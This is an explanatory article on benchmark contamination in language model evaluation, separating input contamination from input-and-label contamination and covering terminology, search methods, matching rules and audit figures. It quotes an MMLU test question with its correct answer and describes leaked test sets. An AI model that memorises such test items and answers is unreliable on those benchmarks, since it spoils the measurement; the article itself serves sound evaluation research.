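# Input contamination and input-and-label contamination in language model evaluation

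## Evaluation items, training data and two kinds of leak

In language model evaluation, data contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers, and a score on it should show how well a model answers questions it has not seen. But developers gather most of their training text from the public web, which also contains many benchmarks or the texts people made them from, so a model can be trained on a test question before it is tested. In *input contamination*, the training text includes the question without the answer, while in *input-and-label contamination* it includes both together, so the model may be able to recall the answer instead of working it out. The effect of input contamination is harder to judge, because it may leave the score unchanged and still weaken the conclusions people want to draw from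 it.

### One question, taken apart

An evaluation item is a single test case. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark with 15,908 items, all multiple-choice questions, ranging from elementary to professional level. *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) works through a multiple-choice question about ACT, the psychologist John Anderson's theory of cognition. The question reads "The flaw in Anderson's ACT theory was that some considered it", followed by a blank and four options. These are that the theory applied only to a motor system (A), was untestable (B), left its elements undefined (C) or made cognition too complicated (D). The correct answer is B.

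The input is everything the model receives at test time, which for this item means the unfinished sentence and all four options. In a reading test the input would include the passage, and in a translation test it would be the sentence to translate. The label is what the scorer compares the model's output with. For the ACT question it is a single letter, and for a translation or summary it is a whole text. In a multiple-choice question, the input already contains the words of the right answer, here option B, but doesn't mark them as correct. A copy of the question and all its options without the answer key therefore contains only the input.

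### Pretraining and the ways of testing

A language model first learns by pretraining on a huge body of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). Throughout this text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable. The procedure treats questions and answers like any other text, so the model also learns to continue quiz pages.

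Collections of training text are too large for anyone to read. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines one called C4, which holds about 156 billion tokens filtered from a single month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A developer who trains on such a collection may not know which evaluation items it contains.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, set out the usual terms for ways of testing a finished model. In fine-tuned testing, the tester first changes the model's weights by training it further on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. In few-shot testing, the weights stay fixed and the tester puts some solved examples into the prompt before the new input. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, and MMLU sets aside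 five questions per subject for this use. One-shot testing uses a single solved example, and zero-shot testing uses only an instruction in ordinary language.

A fine-tuned score measures how well a model does a task after training on labelled examples of it. People cite a zero-shot score as evidence that a model can do the task without such training. If the pretraining data included the test questions, that evidence is open to doubt, but the fine-tuned score may not be open to the same doubt.

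### Input contamination and input-and-label contamination

The two terms come from Dodge and colleagues, who searched C4 for test items from well-known benchmarks. Input-and-label contamination occurs when a task's labels are available in the pretraining data. The training and test data are then not properly separated, so the test set is unsuitable for evaluating the model. Input contamination occurs when test examples appear in the pretraining data without their labels. Dodge and colleagues treated it as the milder problem but warned about it in zero-shot and few-shot tests.

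The ACT question can illustrate both. Suppose a student posts the question and its four options on a forum to ask for help, and nobody replies. A crawler saves the page, which ends up in a model's pretraining data. This is input contamination, because the model has been trained on the question and options without anything on the page to indicate that B is correct.

Now suppose a flashcard site prints the same question with "Answer: B" underneath. Pretraining on that page causes input-and-label contamination. It makes B more probable after exactly these words, so when a tester later poses the question, the model can produce the right letter without knowing anything about Anderson.

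Li and colleagues found pages showing each kind of contamination for MMLU questions. One page overlapped almost completely with a test question and its answer, scoring 0.93 out of 1. Another contained a question but neither its options nor its answer. They classified this second page as input contamination, although it contained only part of the input.

The location of the answer also matters. A model processes a limited amount of text at a time, which for GPT-3 was 2,048 tokens. If the question is on the forum page and an answer key reading "14. B" is in a separate document, the training data contains both, but the model has little chance to connect them.

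Brown and colleagues had drawn the same contrast a year before it had a name. Their automatic search flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks, where an item consists of a passage, a question about it and an answer. They inspected a number of the matches by hand, and in each case GPT-3's training data contained the passage but not the question and answer. The model therefore gained "only background information" and could not have memorised the answer to a specific question. The search also flagged a quarter of the items in a German–English translation test, where the matches they inspected were text in one language, mostly snippets of news, with no translation attached.

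### What each leak shows the model

To define the difference exactly, let x be the input and y the label. The distribution of inputs, p(x), gives the probability of each input, and so determines which topics, wordings and lengths are common in the test. The conditional distribution p(y|x), read "the probability of y given x", gives the probability of each label for a given input. The ACT question has one correct answer, B, so p(B|x) is 1 and the other three letters have probability 0. A news article has many acceptable summaries, so p(y|x) is spread over all of them.

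A language model has its own estimates of these probabilities; call them q. Pretraining on a page raises the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text of that page. If the page contains only the question, the quantity that goes up is

log q(x).

If the answer follows the question on the page, it is

log q(x, y) = log q(x) + log q(y|x).

A test measures the last term, since the tester supplies x and checks which y the model produces. A leaked pair includes the y for this x, so it trains the model on the quantity the test scores, while a leaked input includes only x.

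Training on a question's wording can change the model's answer to it, because the same weights produce both q(x) and q(y|x), so the formula does not prove that a leaked input is harmless. However, nothing in log q(x) pushes the change towards the correct answer. Whether the answer moves that way depends on how much the inputs alone reveal about the labels, which varies from task to task. When the answer key is in a separate document from the questions, the two documents contribute log q(x) and log q(y), and no term links a particular y to its x.

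### How test items get into the training data

Dodge and colleagues describe two ways benchmark text can end up on the web. People may build a benchmark from text already there, as with the IMDB film reviews and the CNN/DailyMail news articles. Or they may make the benchmark and then upload it, for instance to the code-sharing site GitHub, so that others can use it.

An uploaded test file normally leaks inputs and labels together, because it lists each input beside its label unless the benchmark's makers hold the test labels back. Borrowed web text can leak inputs alone, but it can also include the answers. Students collected the MMLU questions from free online sources, including practice questions for a professional psychology examination, and practice questions often come with an answer key. Li and colleagues searched for the items of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and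 found that for every benchmark, most of the items they matched had the answer on the page.

When a benchmark item borrows from existing material, a model can train on that material without seeing the item. For example, a psychology textbook may state that critics found ACT untestable without posing the benchmark question. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, call this derivative contamination and separate it from direct contamination, in which the item itself reaches the training data in some form. They distinguish the two by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. Privacy would not prevent exposure to the material behind a genomics benchmark that its makers wrote from published case reports.

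Their definition has a sensible limit, however: earlier access counts as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score by some route other than the ability that the tester claims to measure. MMLU's creators wanted to test how well models extract useful knowledge from the text they train on. A model that learned about ACT from a textbook and then chose B has done what MMLU is for. If the tester claims to measure reasoning from evidence, the same sort of recall would be a fault. (Angulo and colleagues add a category for answers that a model fetches during the test, say by searching the web. No inspection of training data would reveal those.)

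The evidence for the upload route has changed a good deal. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues found many test files on GitHub from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two popular collections of language-understanding tasks. They searched the unfiltered Common Crawl text for phrases from these files and read the matching documents, none of which was a copy of a benchmark. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) cited the 2021 paper as having found test sets crawled from GitHub, but that paper's appendix reports that the search found none.

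By November 2026 much stronger signs of leaked test files had appeared. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes tests of four public base models. Given five solved examples and an MMLU algebra question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered the question and then wrote out the next three questions of the test set in their original order, with options and correct answers, although none of them was in the prompt. A copy of the test set is a more likely source than scattered quiz pages, which would hardly preserve that order. The same model reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, including the reference solutions and in one case a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. These outputs are good evidence of leaked question-answer pairs, but they do not show whether a crawler picked up the files by accident or somebody put them in.

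### Rival vocabularies

Researchers use several names for these leaks. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, say that the field has no standard way of summarising contamination. Their basic definition is that the training set and the test set share at least one element. If an element is a pair (x, y), this definition excludes an input that leaks without its label, and the survey covers that case under a separate heading, "text contamination".

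That term comes from *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*. In that paper, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted test items in the training data of small models and compared the results. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) did the same on a larger scale for machine translation, so they refer to source and target sentences. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied programming tasks and distinguished four cases.

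| Study | x without y | x together with y | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues | input | input-and-label | none |
| Sainz and colleagues | raw text | annotation | guideline |
| Jiang and colleagues | text | ground-truth | none |
| Kocyigit and colleagues | source-only | full | target-only |
| Yang and colleagues | input-only | paired | output-only, unpaired |

The terms in a column have similar but not identical meanings. Jiang and colleagues' ground-truth contamination includes the prompt that they later use in the test, so the model is also trained on the test's format. The same is true of Kocyigit and colleagues' full contamination, in which the German sentence follows the word "German" and its translation follows the word "English", exactly as in the test. A real flashcard page may look nothing like the prompt.

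Sainz and colleagues define raw text contamination as exposure to the original text in its unannotated form. That text is the whole input when the task is to mark the names in a Wikipedia sentence, but only part of the input when annotators wrote questions about a Wikipedia article. Annotation contamination covers the labels of a benchmark's training examples as well as those of its test items. Leaked test labels invalidate the experiment completely. If only the training labels leaked, the model can still be compared with models trained on the same examples, but its results cannot be called zero-shot or few-shot. Guideline contamination, which has no counterpart in the other schemes, means that the model was exposed to the instructions written for the annotators. These instructions give a general rule for p(y|x) and may not reveal any test items.

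The remaining categories matter most where the label is a long text. Yang and colleagues give the example of using a model to write tests for a piece of code. The code and its existing tests may both be on GitHub but in separate files, which makes the contamination unpaired. In translation from Java into ArkTS, a language for Huawei's HarmonyOS, the model's training data may include the Java program but no ArkTS, so only the input has leaked. In output-only contamination, only the label has leaked. The scheme of Dodge and colleagues has no category for this. When they looked for leaked summaries, they searched C4 for the summary alone and counted every match as input-and-label contamination, whether or not C4 also contained the article.

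## Working out which part of an item has leaked

When a search program finds part of a test item in the training data, it returns a document with some matching words. Somebody then has to open the document and decide which part of the item it contains. This procedure works for most tasks:

1. Write out the item as the model receives it in the test, and separate the label from the input. If the input has several components, such as a passage and a question, list each one.
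2. Open the matching document as it stands in the training data, and note which components are in it.
3. Look in the same document for the label, and for anything else that would let a reader copy down the right answer without doing the task.
4. If the label is there, check whether it is near enough to the input for the model to process both at once.
5. If it is not there, search the rest of the training data for it.

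An item may match many documents. If any of them contains the input together with the label, the item counts as input-and-label contamination, even if all the others contain only the input.

The live web page is a poor substitute for the stored text, because developers filter what they crawl. C4's filters, as Dodge and colleagues describe them, deleted every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark. If a quiz page had a question on one line and "Answer: B" on the next, C4 would contain the question without the answer.

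### Inputs and labels by task

| Task | Input | Label | Input contamination: the page has | Input-and-label contamination: the page has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | one text, or a pair of texts | a class | the text with no sign of its class | the text and its class, under any name |
| Multiple choice | question and options | the correct option | the question, with nothing to single out the right option | the question and a sign of which option is right |
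| Reading comprehension | passage and question | the answer | the passage, the question or both, with the question unanswered | the question and its answer |
| Closed-book questions | the question alone | the answer | the question, unanswered | the question and its answer |
| Summarisation | a document | a reference summary | the document | the document and a summary of it |
| Translation | a sentence or text | a reference translation | the original | the original and a translation |
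| Code repair | a bug report and the faulty code | a working fix | the report, the faulty code or both | the report and the fix |

In multiple choice, the input already contains the words of the right option, so finding them on a page is weak evidence that the label has leaked. Li and colleagues built each search query from the question and only the right option. They counted a match as input-and-label contamination if the page contained both the question and the answer. For MMLU, they found 3,399 items with both and 678 with only the question. But the unanswered forum post about ACT lists all four options, including the right one, B. Such a post could pass their test without revealing the answer, so some of the 3,399 items may have only input contamination. A page reveals the answer only if it ticks the right option, includes an answer key, or gives the right option without the others.

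A web page can leak the label of a HellaSwag item without containing an answer key. In this benchmark, the model reads the start of a short text and picks the true continuation from four options. Li and colleagues give the source as the how-to site WikiHow, where the original article contains the input's opening followed by the true continuation, which is the label, but none of the three false ones. They classify 1,201 of their 1,247 HellaSwag matches as input-and-label contamination, and this count is easier to trust than the one for MMLU.

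In translation, which part of an item has leaked depends on the direction of the test. Suppose the training data contains a German news report but no English version of it. If the model is tested on translating from German into English, the input has leaked. If the benchmark instead tests English into German, the report contains the label, and the leak is output-only.

A code-repair item typically starts from a bug report on a public site such as GitHub. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and the tester runs the project's tests on the changed code. Many different changes could pass, but the developers' own fix does pass, so it can serve as the label. The report and the fix often have separate pages. If only the report page is in the training data, the item has input contamination. Every later release of the software contains the repaired code with nothing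 to connect it to the report, so a copy of a release is output-only contamination, or unpaired contamination if the report is also in the training data. The report and the fix appear together when someone pastes the fix into the discussion under the report, or when the page for the change quotes the report above the altered lines. A comment that explains the fix in words can also reveal the answer, so it helps to read the whole discussion.

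In other programming tasks, the input and label already occur together. Yang and colleagues note that in code generation, where the model writes a function from a description, programmers usually put the description directly above the code, in the same source file.

### When the answer is somewhere else

Many quiz pages print their answers in a key at the bottom. Whether this counts as pairing depends on the length of the page and on how much text the model processes at a time. A page with 50 questions of 80 tokens each has about 4,000 tokens before the key. GPT-3 trained on stretches of 2,048 tokens, so it could never have processed question 1 together with the key. Question 45 is fewer than 500 tokens from the key and would probably have fallen into the same stretch. The page is therefore a paired leak only for the later questions. A model that trains on longer stretches could connect all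 the questions to the key, although it would still have to match "45. B" to the question numbered 45. If the developer has not published the stretch length, the cautious choice is to count the whole page as paired and record the distance between the questions and the key.

An answer key on a separate page makes the leak unpaired, unless that page repeats the questions. Automatic searches can easily miss a key that is far from the questions. Li and colleagues compared each query with a stretch of page no more than twice the query's length, to avoid matches out of context. A search limited in this way would count a page with its answer key at the bottom as input contamination only. This error is in the opposite direction from the one with the forum post, and nobody can tell from the totals which is larger.

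The answer may also come first, as when a summary stands above its article. Training on such a page raises

log q(y) + log q(x|y),

in which the last term is the probability of the article given the summary. The test measures q(y|x), the other way round. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, still count this as contamination, under the heading of "noising", which covers any change to the form of an item. They also include paraphrases and alternative correct answers there, so a different summary of the same book counts as a leak of the label. It makes sense to follow them and call all of these paired, with a note of what differs.

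### Labels with no meaning of their own

Searching training data for "B" or "positive" on its own is useless, because such labels appear everywhere and aren't tied to a particular test item. Palavalli and colleagues define contamination as any leak of information that signals the correct label of at least one test item. A bare class name doesn't meet that definition, but a summary or translation can, even without its input. Output-only contamination therefore hardly exists for classification or lettered multiple choice.

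Even after the input has been found, the label may be hard to recognise. RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, has the labels "entailment" and "not entailment", but a file may store them as 0 and 1. A website may list the options of a multiple-choice question in a different order, so that its "Answer: C" is the benchmark's B. The person sorting the items therefore has to compare what the labels mean. Even a copy of the official test file has to be checked for labels, because the benchmark's makers may have withheld them.

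Palavalli and colleagues generally do not count an input leaked without its label as contamination, because it gives no information about the correct label. They call this transductive learning, the name for training on unlabelled test inputs before predicting their labels. The same set of matches could produce a contamination rate of 50% under Dodge and colleagues' terms and zero under Palavalli and colleagues'. A published rate is hard to interpret without separate counts for inputs and labels.

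### Source texts that carry their own labels

A film or product review often sits beside a star rating, and benchmark makers turn such ratings into labels. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, treat these benchmarks as compromised even if the finished dataset never reached the model's developer, because the page with the review already shows the label in another form, such as nine stars out of ten instead of "positive". If the training data includes the rating next to the review, the input and label have leaked together. They give the same warning about other labels derived automatically from a page, such as the emoji in a post or the link that identifies a person in a Wikipedia article.

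Sometimes a page reveals only part of the label. MultiCoNER 2 is a benchmark in which the model marks names in Wikipedia text and sorts them into types. Sainz and colleagues point out that Wikipedia's markup helps to show where the names begin and end, but it doesn't give their types. They classify this as raw text contamination, which Palavalli and colleagues equate with transductive learning, but a page with its markup intact contains information about the label as well as the input. If the developer stripped the markup before training, only the input leaked.

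Labels that people assigned by hand can also leak. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, which annotators judged positive or negative one at a time. Dodge and colleagues found 200 of its 1,821 test sentences in C4. If a review's overall rating appeared with the text, it would hint at the label of each sentence but not determine it, since a bad review may contain a sentence of praise. Jacovi and colleagues worry that a model may remember and use such context, and they advise benchmark makers to drop any item whose original page strongly indicates the answer. It is best to record such a hint as input contamination with a note, and to reserve input-and-label contamination for pages that determine the label.

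### Passages, facts and missing words

In SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia, the answer to each question is a phrase from the passage. A leaked copy of the passage therefore contains the words of the label, but it doesn't connect them to the question, and the model is given the same passage during the test. This is input contamination in which only the passage has leaked, not the question. Many questions in DROP, another reading test, require counting or subtraction, so the passage may not contain the answer.

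A closed-book question has no passage, so the same page is treated differently. If the question is who proposed evolution in 1859, an encyclopedia article on Charles Darwin supplies the fact but not the question, so it is derivative contamination at most, like the psychology textbook for the ACT question. A trivia page that gives the question with the answer "Charles Darwin" is a paired leak.

The line is harder to draw for LAMA, which tests factual knowledge by having the model fill a gap in a sentence, such as "Dante was born in ___". An ordinary statement of the fact may be the test item, word for word, with the gap filled in. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 and found 1,585 of the 34,014 sentences in one part of LAMA, and 314 of the 5,528 in another. They listed these as leaked labels, since a model could answer by retrieving the sentence. By the mechanical test they are right, because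 the input and the missing word appear side by side. As with MMLU, whether this makes the score wrong depends on what the tester claims. The item is unfair only if the claim is that the model can state the fact in wording that was not in its training data.

In LAMBADA, the model supplies the last word of a passage from a novel, so any copy of the novel contains both the input and the label. When the score is the probability that a model assigns to a text, as in the Wikipedia language-modelling tests, there is no separate label, and every copy of the text leaks the whole item. Brown and colleagues found four such tests almost entirely in GPT-3's training data and left them out of their results.

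### Half an input

QNLI is a classification test made from SQuAD. The model receives a question and a sentence from Wikipedia and decides whether the sentence contains the answer. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the questions and sentences separately and found 2,931 of the 5,463 sentences (53.6%) but only 97 of the questions (1.8%). The complete input can therefore have leaked for at most 97 items, so reporting 53.6% as the share of leaked inputs would overstate it by a factor of about thirty or more.

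When both components turn up, it still matters whether they are in the same document. If two sentences from an inference test appear together, they probably come from the benchmark, but either could easily appear alone in a news story. Searching one field at a time loses this information. On the submission form for Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public benchmark-checking service, users enter the question field of a question-answering test and the passage or context field of a language-understanding test. A high result for a reading test may only mean that its passages come from Wikipedia. The practical remedy is to report separate figures for each component and for the complete input.

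### How early developers sorted their matches

In 2019, OpenAI tested GPT-2 on CoQA, a reading test in which the model answers a series of questions about a passage. About 15% of the documents in CoQA's news section were in GPT-2's training data, and the model scored about 3 points higher on those. Over the whole benchmark, which has five sections, the researchers estimated the gain at 0.5 to 1 point. They could rule out leaked questions and answers because CoQA was released after they had finished collecting links for the training data. Dates are the easiest evidence to get, but they can rule out leakage only for the parts of an item that annotators newly wrote, since the passages may come from older sources.

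"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" examines matches between its training data and the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the model works out what a pronoun refers to. Ten items shared a sequence of eight words with the training data. Two of these matches were accidental. Of the other eight, only one was in a context that gave away the answer, so seven items had input contamination and one had input-and-label contamination. Overall, the paper concludes that overlap gave a small but consistent benefit.

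A year later, Brown and colleagues flagged an item for GPT-3 if it shared a sequence of 13 words with the training data, or a shorter one for some benchmarks. This left 38 of 7,353 items unflagged in QuAC (another test with a conversation about a passage), 737 of 11,873 in SQuAD 2.0 and 638 of 9,536 in DROP. A question with fewer than 13 words is too short to produce a 13-word match, whereas a long passage contains many sequences that could match, so the flags mostly came from the passages. The researchers also found similar flagging rates for validation sets and test sets, even though some test sets had no labels, as one would expect if the inputs caused most of the matches.

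Brown and colleagues confirmed the passage-only pattern by reading the matching documents. For DROP, they checked that every match contained the passage and none of the questions or answers. For the other two datasets, they made this claim only for the matches they had inspected. They concluded that a model with access to the passage had not cheated, and treated the flags as false positives. Dodge and colleagues would call these matches input contamination. The Winograd result was less reassuring, because GPT-3's training data contained 132 of the test's items, though in a different format. Brown and colleagues marked the score with an asterisk but did not say how many of the 132 included their answers.

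For PaLM, a Google model from 2022, Li and colleagues describe a rule based on proportion: an item is contaminated if 70% of its eight-word sequences occur in the training data. Whether such a rule can separate passages from question-answer pairs depends on what the searcher applies it to. Consider a passage of 150 words with a ten-word question and a two-word answer. Together they have 155 eight-word sequences, and 143 of these lie within the passage. If the searcher treats the item as one text, a copy of the passage alone reaches 92% and the item counts as contaminated. A page with only the question and its answer reaches 3% and escapes, although it is the more damaging leak. Applied to the passage and to the question-answer pair separately, the same rule would classify both pages correctly. (Jiang and colleagues describe PaLM's rule differently, as a test on the sentences of the training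 documents, and they warn that shared words alone can make harmless text look contaminated.)

Even if only passages leaked into one collection of training text, the next collection still has to be checked. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open collection of three trillion tokens, reports finding entire datasets from GLUE and SuperGLUE, as well as the Winograd Schema Challenge. Many of the copies were in the collection's code portion, because public GitHub repositories often include them. Dodge and colleagues had found no such copies in the web crawl behind C4.

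### Assigning a match

| What the training data contain | Assign to |
|---|---|
| The complete input, and nothing that settles the label | input-only |
| One component of the input, such as the passage | input-only, with the component named |
| The input, and a hint that does not settle the label | input-only, with a remark |
| A summary, translation or fix, without its input | output-only |
| A bare letter or class name, without its input | no leak |
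| The input and the label in separate documents, or too far apart for the model to process together | unpaired |
| The input and the label close together, in either order | paired |
| The input beside a rating, or another correct answer, that settles the label | paired, with a remark |
| The complete sentence from which the test removes a word | paired, with a remark if the test is of factual knowledge |
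| A statement of the fact behind a closed-book question, without the question | none of the four; record as derivative |

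## Searching for inputs and for labels

The kind of contamination a search finds depends on what it looks for. A search for questions alone cannot count leaked answers, while a search for each question and its answer as a single string may miss questions that leaked without their answers. Anyone can run both searches if the developer has published the training data. Otherwise, outsiders have to infer from the model's behaviour what the data contained, and this rarely shows whether an answer leaked.

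### Searching open training data

Searches for leaked benchmark items should cover the final training data, after all filtering, because filters can make leaks more common. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) mixed 35 benchmark items, each with its solution, into about 100,000 web documents and ranked the documents with programs that developers use to select high-quality text. One of these programs, which had helped to select the training data for the open model OLMo 2, placed every item from MMLU and every item from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5%. A developer who kept only the top 5% of documents would therefore make such items 20 times as common in the data.

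The search starts with normalising the benchmark and the training text, so that trivial differences don't hide a match. Dodge and colleagues ignored capitalisation and punctuation. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper on an open training collection, also standardised the character encoding and dropped common English words. It filtered out stock phrases and exam instructions, and ignored any 13-word sequence that also occurred in the benchmark's own training examples, which prevents false alarms from wording that recurs throughout a benchmark. In maths and code, however, punctuation can change the question, so different problems may match after normalisation.

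The next step is to search for each part of the item separately. Many answers, such as "B" or "7", are too short to search for, so it is better to find the question first and then look for the answer in the documents that contain it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this practical for very large collections in *Infini-gram mini*. Their index covers 46 terabytes of text and can count a string and retrieve the documents that contain it within seconds. When they searched for questions from question-answering benchmarks, a large majority of the matched questions appeared with the correct answer. For reading tests they searched for the passage instead, so their highest contamination rate, 40% for SQuAD, probably doesn't measure how many questions leaked.

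Parts that a program finds separately may come from unrelated pages. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, dealt with this by counting an item only if a single document contained all its input fields. They applied the rule to 82 benchmarks and four training collections. For 67 of the benchmarks, fewer than 5% of the test items met the condition in any collection. In RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama models, every item of COPA did. (COPA is a test of reasoning about causes and effects.)

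Elazar and colleagues call benchmarks like COPA unusable for fair evaluation, but their rule checks only for the inputs. If both input parts of every item occur together, the collection probably contains a copy of the benchmark file with its labels, but someone has to check the documents to confirm this. The rule can also produce false matches in very long documents. The longest document in RedPajama is an encyclopedia of over 28 million tokens, where two short sentences could match despite being thousands of pages apart.

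The last step is to read a random sample of the matches. Godey and colleagues searched for MMLU questions without their options and found that some matches were meaningless because the question was too general, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" The search also missed leaked questions that a website had formatted differently. A sample of 100 matches is enough to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, what share include the answer. Reading matches can't reveal what the search missed, so it also helps to search by hand for some of the unmatched items, using a few distinctive words from each.

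### Matching rules and their errors

A matching rule sets how much of an item the training data must contain for the item to count as leaked. Dodge and colleagues required the whole text, so their rule can miss a leaked item if a single word differs. The rules for GPT-3 and PaLM were looser. GPT-3's required only one shared sequence, and PaLM's required a fixed proportion of the item's short sequences to appear in the training data.

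*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) describes the rule for Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. The model's developers looked for runs of at least ten tokens that an item had in common with the training data, allowing up to four mismatches, and calculated the percentage of the item's tokens in such runs. They treated an item as badly contaminated if that percentage was at least 80%. Singh and colleagues added a rule called longest match, which divides the length of the longest single run by the length of the item.

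Li and colleagues used METEOR, a score for judging translations that also accepts other forms of a word. They flagged an item when its METEOR recall was over 0.75. This is roughly the share of the query's words that occur on the page, with a penalty if they are in a different order. (An appendix to an earlier version of the paper gives the threshold as 0.8.)

These rules can give completely different results for the same item. Suppose an item has 20 words and the last two are the answer. The table shows each rule's result for three possible leaks, treating words as tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, the Llama 2 rule here uses a minimum run of eight words and allows no mismatches.

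| Rule | Two eight-word fragments of the question, on unrelated pages | The first 16 words, on one page | The whole item with its answer, but with the tenth word changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | clean | clean | clean |
| One shared run of 13 words (GPT-3) | clean | leaked | clean |
| 70% of eight-word sequences (PaLM) | 15%, clean | 69%, clean | 38%, clean |
| 80% of words in shared runs (Llama 2) | 80%, leaked | 80%, leaked | 95%, leaked |
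| METEOR recall over 0.75 | 40%, clean | 80%, leaked | 95%, leaked |
| Longest match (no fixed threshold) | 40% | 80% | 50% |

The third leak is the most damaging because it includes the answer, but three of the rules miss it. Three rules count the second as a leak even though it doesn't include the answer. The percentages don't show whether the answer is on the page, so evaluators still need to search for the question and the answer separately.

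Singh and colleagues compared four of these rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models. They judged a rule by whether the items it flagged had raised the model's score. Longest match found a significant effect in 54 combinations of model and benchmark, while each of the other three found one in 33 to 37. Only longest match found an effect on GSM8K, MATH (a harder set of maths problems) or MBPP (a programming test). Fragments such as "a mosaic with chips of", which occur in many unrelated texts, caused errors in the other rules. Longest match did worse than the others on HellaSwag. Rules missed leaks that mattered when they required matching runs of more than eight tokens or ignored text that occurred only once in the training data.

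A rule that correctly found every leaked question would do badly in this comparison if leaked questions alone didn't raise scores. On the five multiple-choice benchmarks, Singh and colleagues also attached the correct option to the prompt before searching, so their results there cannot separate the two kinds of contamination.

Some developers avoid false alarms by ignoring very common phrases. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a search for sequences of 8 to 13 tokens that skips any sequence with more than 10,000 occurrences. The researchers judged from examples that matches began to be common phrases instead of real benchmark text at around 300 occurrences, so the 10,000 cutoff left a wide margin. When their program found a match, it deleted the match and up to 200 characters on each side, and kept the rest of the document. On a page with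 a long explanation, this could delete the question and leave the answer, which would turn a paired leak into an output-only one.

### Inputs and target texts in C4

Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact matches to benchmark inputs and labels. For tasks in which the model writes a text, the label is the target text, and they found between 1.87% and 24.88% of the targets, depending on the dataset. The highest rate was for TIFU's short summaries of Reddit posts (19,843 of 79,740), and the lowest was for its longer summaries (790 of 42,139). For XSum, which has one-sentence summaries of news articles, the rate was 15.49%. Much of this variation probably comes from requiring exact matches, since a long text has more places where a small difference can prevent a match.

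These searches ignored the inputs, so some of the matches may not be input-and-label contamination. The TIFU matches probably are, because a copy of the Reddit page would include the post as well as the summary. In WikiBio, the model turns a table of facts into a biography, and 3.72% of the targets were in C4. In AMR-to-text, the model writes a sentence from a diagram of its meaning in a special notation, and 10.43% of the targets were in C4. C4's filter against lines without final punctuation would have removed most tables and notation, so many of the matches for these two benchmarks are likely to be output-only contamination. Their figures are therefore only an upper limit for input-and-label contamination.

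For classification tasks, mostly from GLUE, they searched for the inputs and found between 1.8% and 53.6%. Both extremes come from QNLI, where the low rate for questions limits the share of complete inputs. The same reasoning gives an upper limit for every test whose input has two parts:

| Test | First part found in C4 | Second part found in C4 | Whole inputs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | sentence, 53.6% | question, 1.8% | 1.8% |
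| STS-B | 18.3% | 18.6% | 18.3% |
| MNLI | premise, 15.2% | hypothesis, 14.2% | 14.2% |
| RTE | 6.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% |
| MRPC | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| WNLI | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

Two other tests, CoLA and SST-2, have a single sentence as their input, so their rates (14.4% and 11.0%) already refer to whole inputs. The highest possible rate for complete inputs in this part of the audit is therefore 18.3%, about a third of the headline figure. The true rates for tests with two-part inputs could be much lower, because the two parts may have matched for different items or in different documents.

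### Counts for six multiple-choice benchmarks

Li and colleagues could not search any model's training data directly, so they used the web as a substitute. They searched Bing for each item, then checked whether Common Crawl had indexed the matching page's address. The counts below are for pages from October 2020 to October 2023.

| Benchmark | Items | Input-only | Input-and-label |
|---|---|---|---|
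| C-Eval (Chinese examinations) | 1,346 | 69 (5.1%) | 547 (40.6%) |
| MMLU | 13,987 | 678 (4.8%) | 3,399 (24.3%) |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,172 | 53 (4.5%) | 283 (24.1%) |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 46 (0.4%) | 1,201 (12.0%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3 (0.2%) | 17 (1.4%) |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 1,267 | 0 | 14 (1.1%) |

Benchmarks drawn from exams have the highest contamination rates, probably because people share and discuss exam questions online. The search found hardly any of Winogrande's items, which were written from scratch.

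On these figures, input-and-label contamination is about five times as common as input-only contamination for MMLU and eight times for C-Eval. But because each query included the correct answer, the search may have missed many questions that leaked without their answers. For the ACT question, the full wording of option B is "Untestable and thus, of uncertain scientific value". Filling the blank with this option gives an 18-word query, of which 11 words come from the question. A page with only the question therefore contains 61% of the query. Even if "and" and "of" happened to occur nearby, the figure would rise only to 72%, still below the 75% threshold, so Li and colleagues' method would class the item as clean.

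Items with short answers don't have this problem. If a question has 30 words and the answer is a single number, a page with only the question covers 97% of the query. Whether the method can detect input-only contamination therefore depends on the length of the answer. If the query includes the answer, the search engine is also likely to rank pages with the answer higher, which may add to the bias.

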